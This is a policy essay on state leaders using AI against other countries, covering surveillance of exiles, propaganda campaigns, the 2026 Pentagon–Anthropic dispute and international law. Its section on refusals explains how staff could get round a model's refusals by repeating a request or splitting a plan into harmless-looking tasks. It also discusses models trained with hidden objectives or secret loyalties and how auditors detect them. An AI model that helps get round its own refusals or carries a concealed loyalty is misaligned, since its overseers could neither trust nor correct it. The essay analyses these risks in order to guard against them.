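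Brown and colleagues think the group that targeted activists was probably a contractor. Leaked documents show that another Chinese contractor, I-Soon, priced data from Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000 and access to a Vietnamese traffic police website at $15,000. AI could reduce these prices, but human hackers were already cheap enough for large campaigns.

#### What AI adds

AI may help governments more with choosing and tracking targets than with breaking into their phones. A police force that once needed a Tibetan speaker to read an exile group's posts can now have a model translate thousands of them and pick out plans for a protest. Harrison and Wisniak describe how software could match faces in a single photograph of a demonstration to a government database, or map a diaspora from its members' messages and payments. They acknowledge that some of their examples are hypothetical.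 Deibert points to research in which language models identified the people behind anonymous social media accounts, so activists who wrote under false names years ago could now be at risk.

Face searches can also endanger people who never protested. Suppose a government compares 200 faces from a demonstration abroad with photographs of 10 million citizens, and the software wrongly matches one pair in a million. The search would produce about 2,000 false matches, or ten for every protester. Careful police could rule out most of them by checking who was abroad that day. A government that mainly wants to frighten people may not bother, and might threaten the wrong family.

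Some of the most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports described operations that involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, and that used Chinese AI models for part of the work.

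In one operation, the staff falsely announced the death of a dissident, Jie Lijian, with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Posts matching that description had appeared in August 2023. The staff also claimed to have filed thousands of complaints against another dissident, Hui Bo, to get his X account restricted. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account but could not confirm why. Much of this work was manual, and AI had not yet replaced the hundreds of people the operation needed.

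OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who appeared to be working for Chinese security bodies and asked ChatGPT to design a system that would monitor "key persons" on social media, download their videos and send alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice about storing data but none about collecting it. The request is not evidence that anyone built the system.

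#### Who gave the order

The link to a leader is strongest in the Khashoggi case. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill Jamal Khashoggi. The crown prince denies ordering the murder. The agencies' conclusion does not show who chose the phones to hack.

The evidence implicates the Chinese state but does not show a specific order from Xi. Brown and colleagues have high confidence that the attackers they traced were working at the government's request. Brown told ICIJ that her team suspected "some sort of directive" to find out whom ICIJ's journalists were talking to. ICIJ (2026) reported that in July 2026 Taiwan charged executives accused of helping Chinese spies target its network. Xi's clearest personal role is in the system that makes such work easy to outsource. In 2017 he made cooperation between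 the military and private companies a national strategy and chaired the commission in charge of it.

### Propaganda for foreign readers

OpenAI's two reports also describe campaigns aimed at the public in other countries:

| Campaign | Content | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister | Memes and videos accusing her of far-right links | At most 4 views per YouTube video; 108 for the most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv |
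| Russian network Rybar | Posts praising Russia and attacking Ukraine | From 57 to more than 150,000 views for posts from one batch |
| Russian-origin campaign in Africa | Articles by a fake scholar, "Dr Manuel Godsin", and Facebook pages posing as news outlets | About 3,000 followers for one page; articles on several African news sites |
| Chinese campaign about American data centres | Comments and cartoons blaming AI for higher electricity bills | Little or no engagement |

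ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the same user later asked it to edit a report on what was clearly that campaign. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. A company's refusal may therefore do little to stop a government that has other models.

One prompt produced the whole batch of Rybar posts. The post with more than 150,000 views came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the one with 57 views came from an account with 827. The quality of the AI's writing therefore cannot explain much of the difference in views. Building a large following still takes time or money, even when text is cheaper to produce.

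The audience figures are incomplete because OpenAI can see what its users write but often cannot see who reads it, and undetected campaigns may have been more successful. The company also competes with Chinese AI developers and had an interest in exposing a campaign against data centres. Still, its figures make most of these campaigns look ineffective, and a company trying to exaggerate the threat would not invent such figures.

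No public evidence links any of the four campaigns to a leader's order. OpenAI thinks the people behind the data-centre campaign probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients. Such a company may be trying to impress a local official with the number of posts it produces, whether or not anyone reads them.

### Why the experiments look more alarming

AI-written propaganda changed readers' minds in an experiment. For *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues showed Americans either real propaganda articles from covert foreign campaigns or articles on the same themes written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original and 43.5% of those who read the AI version.

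Conversations can be even more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Talking to a model changed views 41 to 52% more than reading a short message it had written. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points.

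A campaign has to find its own readers, who are less likely to read carefully than the paid participants in an experiment. Suppose a post gets 150,000 views, each by a different voter, in a country with 50 million voters. If one viewer in ten reads it carefully, and agreement rises by 19 percentage points among those readers, as it did with the GPT-3 articles, the post persuades about 2,900 people, or 0.006% of voters. That number would fall as people forgot the post or heard the other side.

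Many viewers will also already agree with the propaganda they see. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of Americans' exposure to Russian propaganda on Twitter before the 2016 election, and that the exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

This protection could weaken if people got their political information from a chatbot influenced by a foreign government. The chatbot would already have their attention and could answer their objections, as chatbots did in the experiments. In 2025 the American testing centre CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but outsiders can repeat the test. Nobody has shown that such answers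 have changed public opinion in another country.

Audience size also matters much less when the aim is to frighten someone. The fake obituary for Jie Lijian could do harm even if only he and his family saw it. View counts are therefore a poor measure of harassment, though they are a reasonable first measure of a campaign to change an election.

### How to tell whether AI has raised the harm

The most useful comparison is between the same operation before and after it adopts AI. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) makes this comparison for a website linked to a Russian campaign. After the site began using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and they were about as persuasive as before. This is good evidence that AI increased output, but to show that it increased harm, researchers would also need to know whether more people read the articles and still believed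 them weeks later. Social media companies could help by hiding a suspected campaign from a random group of users and comparing their views with those of other users.

To study the effects of surveillance exports, researchers could compare cities that received cameras early with similar cities still waiting for them. If arrests of peaceful protesters rose only where the cameras were working, and arrests for burglary did not change, the cameras would be a likely cause. The researchers would have to record unrest in both groups, since the cities with the most protests may get cameras first.

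Exiles may notice the effects of automated monitoring before they appear in any count of physical attacks. Interviewers could ask how soon after a protest the police visited their families, and whether the police knew about things they had said anonymously or in a minority language. If police who used to take a week began visiting the same evening, and visited the families of protesters who had covered their faces, automated monitoring would be a plausible explanation. Another leak like I-Soon's could confirm it by showing what software the police had used and how many exiles each officer could now follow.

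## What can stop a leader: AI developers, domestic institutions and international law

A leader who wants to use AI against another country may first face resistance from the company that built the model. If the company helps or gives in, courts, legislators and officials at home may still object. Other governments and international courts usually act last, often after people have died.

### Models that refuse

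Anthropic trains its Claude models on a published constitution, a document that describes how they should behave. Under the January 2026 version, Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy. Claude should refuse even if the order comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a gain in power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the person is using fair means such as elections, whether courts and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the plan depends on secrecy. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which rules out helping with persecution or mass surveillance.

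Rules like these could restore some of the refusals that would disappear if AI replaced soldiers and officials. But a leader's staff can repeat a request after the model refuses it. If a model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. Staff could also split a plan into tasks that look harmless. Forethought therefore recommends that companies log how people use their models and review the logs for patterns across many sessions.

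A government might not use the ordinary version of a model. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company also has specialised models that do not fully fit it. A rule against illegitimate power grabs also does little to protect people abroad, because an elected president who bombs a neighbouring country with the legislature's approval is not seizing power at home.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes the broader rule that developers should design AI agents, especially those used in government, to refuse illegal orders. The aim is to stop leaders from replacing reluctant officials with "AI henchmen". How much this would help foreigners depends on which laws the agents follow. If an intelligence chief tells an agent to break into a foreign hospital's records, the law of the chief's own country may allow it. International law might not, but governments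 disagree about how it applies to hacking. The agent would also need enough information to judge whether an order is legal. For example, an agent controlling a drone could not determine whether bombing a house was lawful if it had only the army's word that the house was an enemy command post.

There is little public evidence about how well refusals work against governments. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, the operators apparently went ahead without it.

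### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

A company can also write limits into its contracts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the military use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

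Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department argued that it should decide how to use its tools within the law. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto. He gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for dangers such as sabotage by an adversary. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

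Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to do so. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not cooperate. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military business. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

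Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the memo justifying the label. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. He later said that the department would have had to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to the company's limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

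Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts:

| | Court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | One label, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The other label, which keeps Anthropic out of military contracts |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the label | 8 April: left the label in place |
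| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the military had installed it. The department conceded that the model was no riskier than its competitors, and argued mainly that it did not trust the company. Lin doubted that the fear of sabotage was sincere. Hegseth had been ready to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days earlier, and Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal decision to say "we are very close here". Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its opinions and denied it a fair process. She also refused to delay the ruling by a week, MeriTalk reports.

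The Washington court reached the opposite conclusion about the second label. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think a supplier that openly enforces its own limits poses the kind of danger that allows blacklisting, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

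On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Defense Department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

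The dispute shows that a contract can do little to control a government that already has the model. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits and could not see what the military asked Claude. The limits also left most foreigners exposed, since the surveillance limit covered only Americans and the contract allowed hacking abroad. The limit on autonomous weapons could have protected foreigners, but Anthropic defended it mainly by arguing that models were not reliable enough, and that argument may weaken as models improve.

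Competition between suppliers further weakens refusal. One officer who refuses can sometimes stop an order, but suppliers can block a leader only if every capable one refuses. If five suppliers each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 33% of the time. Punishing one company may also make the others less willing to refuse. Anthropic made a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

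### Whether a company should overrule an elected government

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious objection. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, who may have commercial or political motives. A company that can block an unlawful attack could also block the defence of an ally.

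The main reply is that a company does not overrule a buyer by refusing to sell. Anthropic's lawyer told the Washington court that the department could choose not to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Congress could still decide by law which military uses to allow.

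This reply is convincing as long as the government has other good suppliers and the company states its limits openly. If one company were far ahead of its rivals, its refusal would be close to a veto. A hidden switch that disabled the model during a battle would be much worse than an open refusal, because it would give the model a secret loyalty to the company. Foreigners have no vote over the company or the president, so they are safer when both have to agree to an attack.

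### Audits, shared control and access for several branches

Forethought proposes that governments set rules for legitimate use before AI is capable enough to help with a coup. Government AI should follow the law and not serve a political party's interests. No single person should control enough military AI to take over the state, so orders should pass through several officials or need approval from more than one, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. The armed forces should buy from several independent suppliers, so that no single company can build a hidden loyalty into all their systems.

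Auditors would look for hidden loyalties by examining a model, its training data and, ideally, the code and records of how developers built it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, could talk to the model but not examine its inner workings or training data. This is encouraging, but a government or company with a large technical lead could hide a loyalty much more skilfully.

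After training, a developer can also record a digital fingerprint of the model and store copies in several places. If anyone changes the model later, the fingerprint no longer matches. This check does not detect a loyalty the model already had when the fingerprint was recorded, so Forethought also wants different teams to control different stages of development.

Auditors and legislators need access to AI systems as well as information about them. Forethought proposes telling the legislature, including members of all major parties, and outside experts what the strongest systems can do and how the government uses them. Several groups should also be able to use the AI systems that are best at strategy, so that the president's opponents can check the president's plans with similar tools. AI systems could alert independent bodies if someone asked them for help with a coup.

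A leader could replace the auditors, classify the reports or declare an emergency. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but argues that removing some would need other people's consent, and that removing the rest would have significant downsides if they were already working well. Many leaders might also try to seize power only if it looked easy.

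It gives contracts as one example of a durable safeguard, because a government cannot change their terms on its own. The 2026 dispute only partly supports this, because the Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms but could punish the company and turn to other suppliers.

A limit that keeps one person from directing several battalions of drones might prevent a coup, but it would protect foreigners less, because a few drones are enough to start a war. Requiring several officials to approve each attack abroad would help more, provided the president could not dismiss them for refusing. Courts are most reluctant to intervene in wartime. The Washington court cited the country's active military conflict as one reason for leaving Anthropic's label in place in April.

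### Amodei's plan for Congress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already has its own 14-day version of this wait. Amodei opposes a general pause.

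Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. A rule could favor large companies, for instance, if it cost every company $100 million a year, which is 0.2% of $50 billion in revenue but 10% of $1 billion. Karpf (2026) had questioned an earlier essay by Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agreed that commercial races are dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning this one and asked whether the industry should police itself.

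Outside evaluators and legal penalties would partly address Karpf's criticism, because companies would no longer be the only ones judging themselves. The waiting period would also burden Anthropic, and the heads of three rival developers had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers and choosing evaluators with no financial ties to the companies.

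The plan is also weak as a restraint on political leaders, because its main measures control companies. The tests Amodei had called for in June covered hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A model could pass all four and still help a president plan an invasion. A president who controlled the agency that approves training could also delay a company that had refused his orders. This would be harder if the agency were independent and had to publish its reasons, and if companies could appeal quickly.

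Legislation could still improve the situation. LawAI, which studies AI and the law, argues that Congress should act as soon as possible because the government has been using old powers against AI companies without due process. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. State monitors would not answer to the president, but they would have little say over what the armed forces did with a finished model.

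### What international law forbids

International law protects foreigners directly, at least in principle. A state is responsible for what its armed forces and officials do, and for what private hackers do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Using AI does not change this. If an army's drone unlawfully kills someone abroad, the state must stop such attacks and make up for the harm.

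It can be hard to get a state to comply with an international ruling. In 2022 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of Congo $325 million for harm its forces had done between 1998 and 2003. Uganda began to pay that year. In 1986 the court had ruled that the United States broke international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining that country's harbours. The US government rejected the ruling and vetoed a UN resolution calling on it to comply.

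States must also take reasonable care to prevent activities on their territory from seriously harming other countries. The principle comes partly from a dispute in the 1930s, when fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms in Washington State and Canada had to pay. A government that knows criminals are using local data centres to attack foreign hospitals may therefore have a duty to act. But states disagree about how far the duty applies in cyberspace, and the victim would have to show what the government knew.

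The crime of aggression applies to leaders personally. It covers people who control or direct a state's political or military action and who plan or start a clearly illegal use of force, such as an invasion or a bombing campaign. A drone invasion could qualify, but it is less clear whether a cyberattack could. Spying on exiles would not qualify.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has been able to try the crime of aggression since 2018, but not when citizens of a non-member state, such as the United States, China or Russia, commit it. The UN Security Council could still refer such a case, but each of those three countries can veto the referral. In 2025 the court's members considered widening its jurisdiction over the crime, failed to agree and postponed the question until 2029. No international court has convicted anyone of starting a war since the trials after the Second World War.

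Sitting leaders are also immune from prosecution in other countries' courts. In 2002 the ICJ ruled that one country's courts cannot prosecute another's serving foreign minister, even for war crimes, and the same immunity covers presidents and prime ministers. International courts can sometimes prosecute them, but they rely on states to make the arrest. In 2023 the ICC issued a warrant for Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa that year, but in 2024 he visited Mongolia, an ICC member, which did not arrest him.

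Charles Taylor's conviction shows that a leader's protection may end after he loses power. That prospect could deter some leaders, but it could also encourage a leader who has already committed crimes to stay in office by any means.

### New agreements on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024. States that join must ensure that AI is used in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. However, they do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. Those activities must still comply with other international law, but these exemptions cover most of the ways a leader would use AI against another country.

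After 13 years of talks, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting separate rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to prepare a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

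On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader set of principles, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so an agreement there could cover the states with the strongest AI and armed forces. But human control does not restrain the leader who exercises it, as with nuclear weapons. The independent checks would therefore matter more, if governments let inspectors examine military systems.

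### Why the law is weakest against the strongest states

International rules mostly depend on other states to enforce them, and the states with the most AI can harm the economies of those that try. A country that punished the United States might lose access to chips, cloud services and frontier models. China could withhold other goods that its trading partners need. The United States and China can also block Security Council action, and neither has to accept the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over aggression.

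A powerful state can also pressure the courts. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC's chief prosecutor and several of its judges. The court then decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a European product. A court that depends on a country's technology may find it harder to investigate that country's leader.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project does not require a court, but only a few states could do it. Smaller states can act together. If 20 of them deny an attacker their airspace, ports and banks, the attack may become much harder, even if none of them could win a war against the attacker.

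Law can also restrain a leader through people inside the attacking state. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of Britain's armed forces, demanded a clear assurance that the war would be lawful. The attorney general gave one and the invasion went ahead. This check can fail if a legal adviser tells a leader what he wants to hear. But Boyce's demand at least forced the government to give an answer, and a leader with an army of AI systems might not face such a demand.

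### Protecting the countries at risk

Countries that cannot restrain a foreign leader can still make an attack less damaging. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament allowed the government to move its data to servers abroad. A Russian missile later hit a government data centre, but officials had already copied much of the data elsewhere. Other countries could also store government data abroad and practise running hospitals and power stations without their normal networks.

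Defenders could also get access to powerful hacking models before everyone else, as Forethought recommends. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos to selected organisations for cyber defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. How much such access helps a country at risk depends largely on whether its power companies and hospitals are selected and have the staff to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds.

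Governments could model an AI warning system on a treaty about nuclear accidents. In 1986, countries outside the Soviet Union learned of the Chernobyl disaster after detectors in Sweden picked up the radiation. Within five months, governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to tell others about an accident that might affect them. A similar rule for AI could cover escaped malware, stolen models and weapons that malfunction near a border. A leader who had ordered an attack would not report it, so the system should also accept warnings from companies and victims.

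Crisis lines help only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, which could help smaller states that have no hotline. But a call may be too slow to stop automated forces, so governments would also need to agree in advance on a pause that starts automatically.

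### How to test the restraints

| Restraint | Possible test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rules | Testers pose as officials and spread an unlawful plan over many sessions, using the government's version of the model | The model helps with enough of the plan to make it work |
| Contract limits | An auditor secretly adds simulated forbidden requests to a government system | Nobody detects them |
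| Approval by several officials | Commanders give an unlawful order in a realistic exercise | Every official approves it |
| Audits | One team hides a loyalty in a frontier model and another looks for it | The second team misses it or needs access the law does not guarantee |
| Regulation of AI companies | Researchers compare how the regulator treats companies that accept and refuse government requests | Similar safety problems bring harsher penalties for companies that refused |
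| International law | Researchers compare how strong and weak states respond to similar rulings | Only the weak states comply |
| Defences | Engineers disconnect a hospital or power station during a planned drill | Essential services stop for longer than people can safely manage |
| Incident warnings | A state reports a simulated malware escape | Other countries hear too late to protect their networks |
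| Crisis lines | One side calls without notice at night | Nobody with authority over the forces answers in time |

A restraint that passes these tests can still fail if a leader removes it first. Researchers could keep a public record of every attempt to dismiss an auditor, weaken a model's rules, punish a supplier or leave a treaty. They could check whether the leader succeeded, how long it took, and whether that government used more force abroad in the next two years than similar governments whose restraints stayed in place.
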